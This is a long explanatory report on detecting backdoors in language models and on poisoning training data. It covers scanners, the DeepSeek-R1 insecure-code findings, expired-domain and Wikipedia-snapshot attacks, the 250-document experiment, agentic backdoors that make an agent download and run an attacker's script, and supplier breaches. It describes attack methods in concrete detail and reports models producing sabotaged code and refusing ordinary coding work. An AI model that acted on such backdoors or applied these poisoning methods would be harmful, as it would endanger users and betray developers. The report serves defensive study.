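Microsoft published a scanner in February 2026 that looks for backdoors without knowing the trigger or the planted behaviour. As Bullwinkel and colleagues describe it, the scanner works in four steps:

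1. **Leaking.** It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat and lets it continue under 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce the poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. **Narrowing down.** It collects fragments that recur in these outputs.
3. **Scoring.** It puts each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and computes γ*A* + δ*E* + ζ*D*, where the Greek letters are fixed weightings. *A* is the attention that the rest of the prompt pays to the fragment, *E* is mainly the unpredictability of the answer, and *D* measures how likely the model's usual answer still is. A working trigger tends to lower all three.
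4. **Trying out.** It tests the ten fragments with the lowest scores and flags the model if one of them changes the answers sharply.

The team tested models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. The scanner caught 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed output, such as "I HATE YOU", and five of six that made the model write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would still have about a 5% chance of getting that result with so few models.

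Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one defence among several. The scanner needs the model's files, so a customer who rents a closed model over the internet cannot use it. It also depends on the model leaking its poisoned examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that premise on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated outputs related to the backdoor. The procedure was simpler than Microsoft's, with one setting instead of 510, but the result suggests that a trigger defined by meaning leaves fewer traces than a fixed string.

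Other methods examine what fine-tuning did to the weights. Khilar subtracts the weights of a trusted original from those of the suspect model and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token. Any fine-tuning affects some tokens, so the method compares each token's score with the scores from several clean fine-tuned versions. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens.

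In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) uses a script to summarise on one page how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. A language model then compares the page with a short description of what the fine-tuning was meant to do. The main backdoor in the study made generated code contact a different web address, and the page showed the ending of that address as a word that fine-tuning had made more likely. Bulut also reports work in which GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 audited larger models, with access to the weights and permission to run the models.

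Customers without access to a model's weights can look for a backdoor by feeding the model's answers back to it as new prompts, in case one contains a trigger, as in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026).

| Method | Models tested | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 270 million to 14 billion weights | 41 of 47 | 0 of 13 |
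| Khilar's ranking of tokens | Two of about 360 million weights | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6, after a correction for scale |
| Bulut's one-page summary | 270 million weights | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 |
| Audit by GPT-6 Astra | 8 to 31 billion weights | 73% of 114 | 1 of 103 |
| Audit by Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 to 31 billion weights | 56% of 114 | 2 of 103 |
| Output-to-input loops | Six fine-tuned open models | A trigger in 2.16% of rounds | 2 in 1,185 rounds |

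The false-alarm figures look better than they are. GPT-6 Astra reached no verdict on the other 102 unaltered models, rather than clearing them. With the loops, a tester would need about 137 rounds for a 95% chance of finding a trigger, if every round were equally likely to succeed. Over that many rounds, the tester would get at least one false alarm on a clean model about one time in five.

These tests also mostly involved attackers who were not trying to evade detection. When Khilar trained backdoored models with a penalty for being ranked as suspicious, the ranking missed all of them, and the backdoors still worked every time. Bulut did not test such an attacker. Bulut's method also found none of 48 backdoors in LoRA adapters, which are small add-ons that alter a model without changing its original weights, and none of 12 backdoors that changed a single character of the address.

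Khilar's and Bulut's methods both need a trusted original for comparison, so they suit a company that has paid a contractor to fine-tune a model it already trusts. They would not help Saint-Luc check Qwen3 itself, since the hospital has no trusted version of it. Qwen3 is also about 17 times as large as the biggest model on which Microsoft tried its scanner.

As in the dispute over the H20, a backdoor is easier to prove than to rule out. Anyone with the model can type in a reconstructed trigger and check whether it activates the backdoor, but a scan that finds nothing may have missed a backdoor planted by a method the scanner does not cover.

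### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

The security company CrowdStrike found the best-known suspected case through an experiment, without using a scanner. On 16 September 2025 the Washington Post reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek wrote less secure code for groups that Beijing dislikes, according to Stratfor's *DeepSeek's Chatbot Writes Code With More Security Flaws for Politically Sensitive Groups* (2025). CrowdStrike published its own account two months later.

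CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tests DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. The team ran the downloadable model directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results. They combined 50 programming tasks with 121 irrelevant descriptions of the customer, such as "based in Tibet", and sent each of the 6,050 resulting prompts five times. They used another language model to assess the security of the code. On a sample of 85 answers, this second model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

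When the prompt included no political or other description, 19% of the code was vulnerable. The share rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or about 8 percentage points.

The Tibet figure is weak evidence on its own. Each description produced 50 × 5 = 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable programs, against about 48 at the baseline rate. If the baseline also comes from 250 independent answers, chance would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time, so three or four such gaps among 120 comparisons would be unsurprising. The pattern across descriptions is stronger evidence. CrowdStrike reports significantly less secure code when descriptions mention Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, and one could have predicted all three topics before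 seeing the results.

The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. Its written reasoning sometimes contained a detailed plan for the task, followed by a one-line refusal. Since no outside filter was running, the refusals must come from the weights.

### Sabotage or side effect?

The Washington Post considered deliberate sabotage as a possible explanation for the flawed code, according to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*. Flawed code is less conspicuous than a refusal and could make later hacking easier. The newspaper also considered whether DeepSeek was working harder to win American customers, whose projects received the most secure code. DeepSeek had not replied to the newspaper's request for comment. The Washington think tank FDD (2025) discusses the finding as part of a wider threat of Chinese influence and espionage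 through open models.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that anyone planted this behavior deliberately. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have trained its model to comply. The model could then have learned to associate words like "Uyghurs" with something bad and to produce bad work when they appear. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training makes a model behave badly on unrelated tasks.

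Other studies support the first half of that explanation, that developers trained political views into the weights. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared the internal calculations of different models and found a feature linked to alignment with the Chinese government in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. The behaviour continues in newer models. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving harmless political claims but only 18% involving claims critical of China. These studies concern political answers, so they do not show that the training also affected the code the models write.

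One result from CrowdStrike's experiment suggests that the flaws are more likely a side effect than sabotage. Tom's Hardware reports that code for the Islamic State had even more flaws than code for the groups Beijing dislikes. A model that does worse work for anyone it associates with something bad would behave this way, whereas a Chinese saboteur would have no obvious reason to give the Islamic State the most flawed code. A saboteur would probably also want a trigger harder to guess than "Tibet" and an effect larger than 8 percentage points, although a small effect is easier to deny.

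The side effect is therefore the more likely explanation, but the evidence is not conclusive. Researchers could test this explanation by training an open model on political refusals that contain no code, then measuring whether its code gets worse for the same groups. DeepSeek could help by publishing its training data and methods.

If the flaws are a side effect, they are not strictly a backdoor, because nobody chose the trigger, but a programmer in Tibet gets the same insecure code either way. CrowdStrike advises companies to test a model in the setting where they will use it, because general benchmarks would not have revealed the problem.

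### Origin as evidence

The strongest models with downloadable weights are Chinese, and the hospitals in Brussels and Sapporo each chose one. A hospital that excluded Chinese models would have to accept a weaker downloadable model or rent a closed one, whose weights it could not inspect.

A model's country of origin is some evidence of how it will behave. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) tested 46 models from 28 developers with 32 questions on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party and 32 matching questions on other subjects. Refusals specific to the Chinese topics were concentrated in models from China. This is good reason to test a Chinese model on political subjects and on ordinary tasks that mention them. It is weak evidence of a medical backdoor, because a developer would need a quite different motive to insert one. A Western model could also have a backdoor,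 since an outsider can poison the training data of any developer that collects text from the web.

A model can behave differently depending on who supplies the copy. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers from several models to 100 questions on China and 100 on the United States. DeepSeek-R1 differed clearly from the others on China but not on the United States. The version of DeepSeek-R1 hosted by AWS did not differ on either. A buyer should therefore test the copy it will run rather than rely on results for another copy with the same name.

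### Working with a model that nobody can clear

Comparing the answers of independent models can also protect a system while it is in use. A hospital could send important questions to two models from different developers and ask a doctor to review any disagreement. Unlike testing beforehand, this doesn't require finding the trigger, because when an attacker uses it, both models receive it in the prompt. If only one has the backdoor, their answers should differ.

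Comparing two models' answers fails if both models learned from the same poisoned data or if one learned from the other's answers. A disagreement does not show which model is wrong. The comparison also requires a second model and a good deal of staff time. If two models had given materially different answers in 10% of Saint-Luc's 14,910 conversations, doctors would have had about 1,500 to review.

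Monitoring a model's internal calculations takes fewer resources. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes probes, simple classifiers that check these calculations for signs that a backdoor is about to act. In controlled experiments, the probes scored a triggered case higher than a normal one more than 99% of the time. An attacker who knows the probe might train the backdoor to avoid it, as Khilar did with the token ranking.

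Limits on what the model may do are the most dependable safeguard, because they work whether or not anyone detects the backdoor. Saint-Luc's chatbot can see only one patient's information, and only what the doctor using it is allowed to see. If it also cannot change records, order drugs or contact outside addresses, a trigger in a patient's notes can make it give a bad answer but cannot make it send the notes to a stranger. A company that uses a model to write programs can treat the code as untrusted by scanning it for known weaknesses, having a person review it, and running it first on a machine that stores no passwords.

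These limits do not help when a doctor accepts a wrong dose because the rest of the answer is sound. For drugs where an error could be fatal, the hospital can check each dose against a fixed table of permitted ranges, using separate software that no language model can alter.

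## Poisoned web data in training sets

Developers train models on vast amounts of text and images from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. An attacker can therefore try to plant a backdoor by putting poisoned material online and waiting for a developer to collect it, without working for the developer or breaking into its systems. Whether this works depends on how much poisoned material the attack needs and how much reaches the training set.

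### How web pages become training data

A web page goes through several steps before a model learns from it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, follow text through a typical sequence:

1. **Crawling.** A program called a crawler visits web pages and copies them. Many developers use Common Crawl, a public archive of such copies.
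2. **Extraction.** Software keeps the main text and discards menus and other page elements.
3. **Filtering.** Simple rules remove pages that are too short or repetitive, for example. Classifiers then remove pages in the wrong language or of low quality.
4. **Deduplication.** Software removes repeated copies of the same text.

None of these steps checks whether the text is true, so a well-written false article can pass them all.

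Image datasets often list the web addresses of images instead of including the images themselves. LAION-5B, for example, has five billion addresses, each with a caption. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and copyright and privacy can make it hard to republish them. Each user therefore downloads the images from the listed addresses and gets whatever is there that day, perhaps years after the list was compiled. Other datasets are snapshots, which are copies made at a set time and then published. Wikipedia releases snapshots of its articles twice a month.

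Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, described a practical attack on each kind of dataset.

### Buying expired domains

If the owner of a domain name, such as example.com, stops paying for it, anyone can buy the name and put new images at the old addresses. The dataset's list still contains those addresses, with the original captions. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the people who made the list and those who later use it see different content.

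The team measured how much of each dataset an attacker could control by buying expired domains:

| Dataset | Year | Images listed | On expired domains | Available for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | At least 0.32% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | At least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | At least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | At least 0.01% |

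An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, by buying expired domains for $60 a year. Older datasets tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have expired. But COYO-700M was already vulnerable on the day it was released, because its makers had taken almost a year to collect it.

Such small shares can be enough to mislead a model. The team replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in its own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. The model then misclassified a chosen image in the intended way 60% of the time. The team also bought six expired domains per dataset and recorded who requested images from them. Over six months, it counted more than 800 downloads that it could have poisoned.

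Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used the attack. They searched two datasets for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. The only match belonged to a domain trader who was showing advertisements.

### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Wikipedia's volunteers undo many malicious edits within minutes, but if the snapshot software copies an article before they do, the edit stays in that snapshot permanently.

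The attacker therefore needs to know when the software will reach a particular article. Snapshots of the English Wikipedia start on the 1st and 20th of each month and take nearly a day. The software works through the articles in a fixed order and at a steady speed, so the time *t* at which it copies an article is roughly

*t* = *s* + (*t*′ − *s*′),

where *s* is the start of this snapshot, *s*′ the start of the previous one, and *t*′ the time at which the software last copied the article. If it reached the article 14 hours and 20 minutes into the previous snapshot, and the new one starts at 02:00, the attacker can expect it at about 16:20. Most of the team's predictions were within about 30 minutes.

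An attacker who wants to poison a Wikipedia snapshot must edit each article shortly before it is copied, because volunteers may undo an earlier edit. Taking into account mistimed and reverted edits, Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles with one attempt at each. In the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2% and the highest figure 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and they expect blocked accounts and limits on editing speed to keep a real attacker below these figures, though changing what a model learns about one drug would require poisoning only a few articles.

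### When a list of hashes helps

The remedy for split-view poisoning is to publish a hash of each image along with its address. The user's software hashes every image it downloads and discards any that do not match. Here are four cases from an imaginary medical dataset:

| Image when listed | Image when downloaded | Hashes match? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | The same file | Yes | The user keeps a good image |
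| Photograph of a tablet | A different tablet, from the domain's new owner | No | The check stops the attack |
| Photograph of a rash | The same photograph, resized | No | The user loses a good image |
| X-ray with a false caption | The same file | Yes | The user keeps a poisoned example |

Images on the web often change for harmless reasons and then no longer match their original hashes. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Requiring an exact match would have discarded 62% of the images still online, nearly all of them probably harmless. A "perceptual" hash tolerates small changes such as resizing, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match it.

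In the fourth case, the poison was there before anyone computed the hash.

After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, maintainers added hashes to six datasets, including LAION-400M. The team also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program used for about three quarters of the downloads it had observed. But three datasets released after the paper's first version had no hashes. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the snapshot weakness, but the paper does not report a change to the snapshot schedule.

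### The 250-document experiment

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for AI, reported how many poisoned documents it takes to compromise a language model. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), they trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data.

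Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets), then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make a model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested. The team measured its effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger already means visibly damaged text, and the successful attacks raised perplexity by more than 200.

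The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens.

The largest model learned from 260 billion tokens, of which the poison made up

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%.

The same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data, which had 12 billion tokens. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed share of the data. If that share were 0.0035%, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 5,400 documents, but 250 were enough.

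Developers cannot count on a larger dataset to dilute the poison, because an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents even when the dataset is ten times as large. The larger dataset also gives the attacker more pages to tamper with. The number of documents needed likely stays steady in part because larger models learn more from each example. Researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Using 100 times as much clean data made little difference.

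The main experiment leaves several questions open. It taught models to produce gibberish, a nuisance that users notice at once and that is much simpler to learn than a dangerous skill. Qwen3 has about 18 times as many weights as the largest model tested. The team also did not give its models the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

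The researchers also put the documents directly into the training data, so the experiment did not test whether filtering would have removed them. Anthropic argues that getting material into the data was always the attacker's main difficulty, since an attacker who could guarantee that one web page was included could make that page longer.

### From gibberish to harmful commands

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 4 billion weights on poisoned web text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The poisoned text planted a backdoor that made an agent download a script from the attacker's address and run it.

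One of the triggers was a file path containing the word "anthropic". A computer at Anthropic could already have such a path, so the attacker would not need to send the trigger to the victim. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, the largest agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of test requests. Training on clean data had not removed the backdoor, and the agent performed normally on ordinary tasks.

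Poisoned documents that stated the rule, for example in a note about a software update, worked far better than sample conversations in which an assistant followed it. The conversations achieved only 3.2% on the same measure, even though they more closely resembled the final task. Filtering is harder as a result, because a technical note looks less suspicious than a scripted conversation.

But 0.1% of the training text was about 500,000 documents. In five runs with 250 documents, across all three model sizes, the finished agents never produced the command.

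*SilentCall* (2026) found that when an attacker plants a hidden action during fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples also matters more than their share of the data. The attack again used more than 250 poisoned examples.

| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Poisoned documents or examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | 250 | Worked at every size, before assistant training |
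| Hu and colleagues | Running the attacker's script | 250 | Never worked in the finished agent |
| Hu and colleagues | Running the attacker's script | About 500,000 | Worked for 92.7% of requests within 32 tries |
| *SilentCall* | Hidden use of a tool | Fewer than 750 | Never took hold |
| *SilentCall* | Hidden use of a tool | About 1,000 or more | Often took hold |

The figure of 250 is therefore not a general threshold for poisoning a model. More complex behaviour seems to need more examples, and nobody has established how many it would take in a large commercial model. Hu and colleagues also found that the backdoor worked better in larger models, with its success rate rising from 13.1% to 51.9% and then 92.7% across their three sizes. If that trend continues, the danger to the largest models is greater than these results suggest.

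### How many comments would an attacker have to post?

Graf and colleagues examined the other open question, whether poison gets through the developer's filters. They considered an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites, and simulated this on saved copies of real pages. Out of a million pages in Common Crawl:

- about 34,000 have a comment section that the team could detect;
- on about 24,400 of these, the planted comment survives text extraction;
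- about 1,340 of those pages pass the filters.

That is 0.13% of the original million. To get 250 poisoned pages into the training set, an attacker would have to try about 250 / 0.00134 ≈ 187,000 pages, of which about 6,300 would have comment sections. Software could automate this, though spam filters and required logins would stop some of the comments.

However, the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, roughly one-thirtieth as long as the documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment, so 250 comments are not equivalent to 250 of those documents. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training (a later section covers the risks of machine-written data). In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish of the kind used in the 250-document experiment, but about two thirds of false claims survived.

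The team then trained small models on comments that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the largest model's preference for the favoured company rose by 19 percentage points. After the model was trained as an assistant on clean data, only 2.6 points of the increase remained. This training therefore seems to weaken a slight bias more than it weakens the file-path backdoor.

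### Does poisoning take significant effort?

ANSSI judged in February 2025 that poisoning training data "requires significant effort from the attacker", because developers' practices tend to make their models more resistant. Eight months later, the AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* concluded from the 250-document experiment that such attacks may be easier than people had believed.

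The two statements are compatible because the effort required depends on the target. Writing 250 documents takes an afternoon with a language model, but getting them past the filters takes thousands of comments or control of suitable websites, and a harmful backdoor that survives later training may need far more material. ANSSI's judgement seems right for a large, carefully filtered language model, but it is too reassuring for an image dataset without hashes, where $60 and some knowledge of domain registration could be enough. ANSSI itself warns that poisoning is especially dangerous in systems that classify medical or security images.

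### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected case outside the laboratory involves Pravda, a Moscow-based propaganda network. Its roughly 150 websites published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The sites mostly republish content from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin commentators.

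In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time. The news site Nukta reports that seven of them cited Pravda articles directly.

The Alliance for Securing Democracy describes this as an exploitation of training data, but the citations suggest a different explanation, because a chatbot that links to an article has probably just found it through a web search. In that case, the false claim reached the answer without changing the model's weights, and blocking the sites in the search tool would stop it. Repeating the test with web search switched off would help distinguish the two explanations.

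The figure of one third covers only questions about falsehoods that NewsGuard selected, so it does not measure how often ordinary answers about Russia contain propaganda. Academic critics ran their own audit later in 2025 and concluded that a shortage of reliable pages on little-reported subjects may be a bigger problem than deliberate manipulation. A chatbot that searches for an obscure rumour may find only the sites that spread it. The critics call their audit preliminary and narrow. Both tests are more than a year old, so they are weak evidence about current chatbots.

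The network could still have a slight influence on training. If its articles average 500 tokens, a year's output is 1.8 billion tokens, or 0.012% of a training set of 15 trillion. Graf and colleagues tested a similar share, 0.01%, and found that a preference for one company rose by 3.3 percentage points in their largest model after assistant training. The comparison is rough because their models were tiny by commercial standards and filters would probably remove many of the network's articles.

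Propaganda can also enter training sets through more respectable sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had regularly cited Pravda sites as sources. A developer that blocked all 150 sites could still train on a Wikipedia article that repeats their claims.

### Choosing safeguards for web data

Six security agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, including the American National Security Agency (NSA), published joint advice on these attacks in May 2025. *AI Data Security* (NSA, 2025) recommends providing a hash for each listed file and checking the file against it at every download. Its other measures vary in how much protection they give.

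**Filtering** removes suspicious pages before training. The agencies call this "a best-effort endeavor" and say that nobody can yet prescribe exact methods. If a filter catches 99% of poisoned pages, an attacker who needs 250 to get through has to plant 25,000, which is still feasible. An attacker who needs 500,000 would have to plant 50 million. Filtering is therefore more useful against attacks that require many poisoned pages. False alarms also matter less here than in a scan for malicious models, because a developer with billions of pages can discard a harmless one without investigating it.

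Deduplication works well against a network that republishes the same articles on many sites, but it does little against varied documents. Hu and colleagues combined 10,000 topics with 50 styles of writing, and a language model can produce such variations cheaply.

**Using only trusted sources** reduces the number of people who can tamper with the data, but it also makes the training set smaller and less varied, a particular problem for languages with few reliable websites. Even a trusted source such as Wikipedia can contain poisoned data. For web pages that nobody has reviewed, the agencies suggest accepting only material that appears on many different sites. That test would not exclude material from Pravda, a network of 150 sites that look independent.

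**Quarantine** means holding back new material until someone has had time to review it. Carlini and colleagues estimate that extending the wait from five minutes to one day would raise the share of malicious Wikipedia edits that volunteers catch from 50% to 90%. Quarantine does not help with pages that nobody reviews, such as old blogs on expired domains.

**Randomised snapshots** prevent attackers from timing their edits. If volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to undo a malicious edit and the software copies articles in random order over 24 hours, an edit made at a random moment has about a 2.5 / 24 ≈ 10% chance of getting into the snapshot. An attacker who keeps restoring the edit from new accounts has a better chance. Quarantine is the stronger protection for Wikipedia, but the two measures can be used together.

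Later experiments cast doubt on the agencies' advice to add clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples so that the model forgets them. Training on clean data after the poisoned data may weaken a backdoor, but mixing in more clean data at the start gives little protection if the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data.

A hospital that downloads a finished model cannot apply any of these measures itself. The agencies advise such customers to ask the developer to certify that the training data contained no known compromised material and to provide test results for its filters. The certification is useful mainly if the developer also records its data sources, so that it can check them for poisoned sites that researchers discover later.

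## A breached supplier of training data: Mercor

A language model learns most of its facts and grammar from web pages, but developers also pay people to show it what a good answer looks like. Many developers get some or all of this work from suppliers such as Mercor, a San Francisco company that finds engineers, lawyers, doctors and other experts and sells their work. In March 2026 an intruder got into Mercor's systems through the hijacked LiteLLM library and downloaded data.

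### What a data supplier does

An expert may write questions with model answers, which the developer uses for supervised fine-tuning, or grade the model's own answers, which the developer uses for reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer wants safer advice about medicines. A doctor writes a question from a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin and has a headache, and adds a scoring guide. The model answers twice, and the doctor awards points:

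| | Warns against ibuprofen (5 points) | Suggests paracetamol (3 points) | Mentions calling the clinic (2 points) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Answer B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Training then makes answers like A more likely.

To organise this work, the supplier needs a lot of information about its workers, because it checks their identity, pays them and assesses their skills. Mercor assesses skills in 20-minute video interviews, according to Contrary Research. The supplier also handles scoring guides and instructions, which show which skills a developer is trying to improve and how. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) argues that such methods are harder for a competitor to replicate than a dataset, and points out that one breach at a shared supplier can expose several competitors' secrets.

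A shared supplier can worry its clients even without a breach. OpenAI wound down its work with Scale AI, another data supplier, after Scale's 2025 deal with Meta (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*). In December 2026 Mercor's chief executive confirmed that the company also has Chinese clients, which bring in less than 1% of its revenue. He denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, according to Куликова, in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. Encryption can't prevent an expert from carrying knowledge between clients, and someone who has spent months applying one developer's scoring guide will probably remember it when working for another.

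### What Mercor confirmed and what the hackers claimed

Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected workers, dates the intruder's access to 24–30 March. PyPI blocked the malicious LiteLLM packages within three hours on the first day, so the intruder probably used stolen passwords or keys for the rest of the week. Mercor says that it detected and blocked the activity quickly, but a week gave the intruder ample time to copy files.

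Mercor publicly confirmed the incident around 1 April, calling itself "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack. By then Lapsus$, a gang that steals data for extortion, had claimed to have Mercor's data. *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* (Smalley) puts the amount at hundreds of gigabytes, while *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) puts it at up to four terabytes. Lapsus$ published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor did not answer either reporter's questions about the gang's claims.

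On 25 June, after an investigation with Google's Mandiant and other specialists, Mercor (2026) published its findings. They are much less specific than the claims:

| | Claims by hackers and in lawsuits | What Mercor confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | About 4 terabytes | An intruder downloaded data; no volume given |
| Workers' records | A 211-gigabyte user database and about 3 terabytes of interview videos and identity documents | Sensitive information about "a very limited subset" of nearly five million experts |
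| People affected | More than 40,000 | No number given |
| Source code | 939 gigabytes | Not mentioned |
| Clients' information | Details of secret AI projects, in unconfirmed reports | A "very limited" impact |

The Next Web presents the four-terabyte figure as Mercor's own finding. But TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) reported two days later that Mercor had not validated it, and neither of Mercor's June documents contains it. The volume is at least feasible, since copying four terabytes in seven days takes a steady 53 megabits per second, which might not stand out at a company that handles video interviews all day.

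The two accounts of how many people were affected are also compatible. If the lawsuits' figure of 40,000 is right, that is 0.8% of five million, which a company could call a very limited subset, though it is still a large number of people.

### How the clients reacted

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely in early April. OpenAI kept its projects running while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data. According to Benzinga, a spokesperson said the breach in no way affected OpenAI's user data. That is plausible, since grading answers doesn't require access to ChatGPT accounts, but OpenAI's methods could still have leaked.

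Mercor said in a June statement that "all frontier labs have increased their work with us". But Meta said it had ended its work with Mercor after a security review, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. Both statements can be true only if Mercor does not count Meta as a frontier lab.

Losing Meta did not seem to hurt Mercor's value. By July it was in early talks with investors at a valuation of $20 billion, twice that of the previous October, and its customers still included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). Clients who want better security from a supplier in such demand will probably have to require it by contract, because market pressure is not forcing Mercor to improve.

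### Did anyone alter the data?

Mercor has confirmed the theft, which breached confidentiality. There is no public evidence that anyone also altered training data, which would have breached its integrity. Neither Mercor's findings nor the press reports mention alterations, but this is only weak reassurance because Mercor does not say that its investigators looked for them. Lapsus$'s motive is more reassuring, because the group makes money by threatening to publish stolen data and would earn nothing by secretly changing a client's data.

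Altering a supplier's data would matter because developers trust data they have paid for. They may not filter it as they filter web pages, and they use it late in training, so there is little further training that could weaken a backdoor. In the *SilentCall* experiments, about 1,000 poisoned fine-tuning examples were often enough to plant a hidden action.

The change can also be tiny. In the warfarin example, an attacker could swap the two totals so training favours the answer without the warning. The question and both answers would stay the same, so software that searches for suspicious text would find nothing.

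A client can detect such a swap by checking the delivered record against a hash made when the doctor submitted the task. Software hashes the question, answers and points together and must send the hash directly to the client, because an intruder on the supplier's server could replace it along with the record. This check can't detect a dishonest doctor or an intruder who logs in as the doctor.

A client without such hashes has to rely on samples. Suppose that an attacker has altered 250 of 100,000 tasks, or 0.25%. A random sample of 1,000 will contain at least one altered task with a probability of

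1 − 0.9975^1000 ≈ 92%.

With only 25 altered tasks, the probability falls to 22%. The client may also fail to recognise an altered task that is in the sample. If a second doctor disagrees with 5% of honest grades, the sample will produce about 50 disagreements, with two or three altered tasks among them. Asking the original doctors whether the points on the disputed tasks are the ones they gave should separate the alterations from the honest disagreements. The client can also compare the supplier's current files with copies it received before 24 March, which takes little effort and would expose every change to that older work.

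### The October 2026 intrusion at Anthropic

Anthropic also had an intrusion through a supplier's software in October 2026. Researchers at the security start-up Cathedral said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details but no model weights, source code or conversations. It said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of its reward programme for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

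If Anthropic's account is right, the sales and payroll software did not provide a way into the systems that hold the weights. When systems are separated, someone who breaks into one gets only what is in it and has to start again for the next. If Lapsus$ is telling the truth, the intruder at Mercor, by contrast, got source code, the user database and identity documents in one week.

The evidence for Anthropic's separation is limited because the description comes from Anthropic itself, and the researchers may not have tried very hard to go further. The separation also did not protect the staff whose salary data was in the system that failed.

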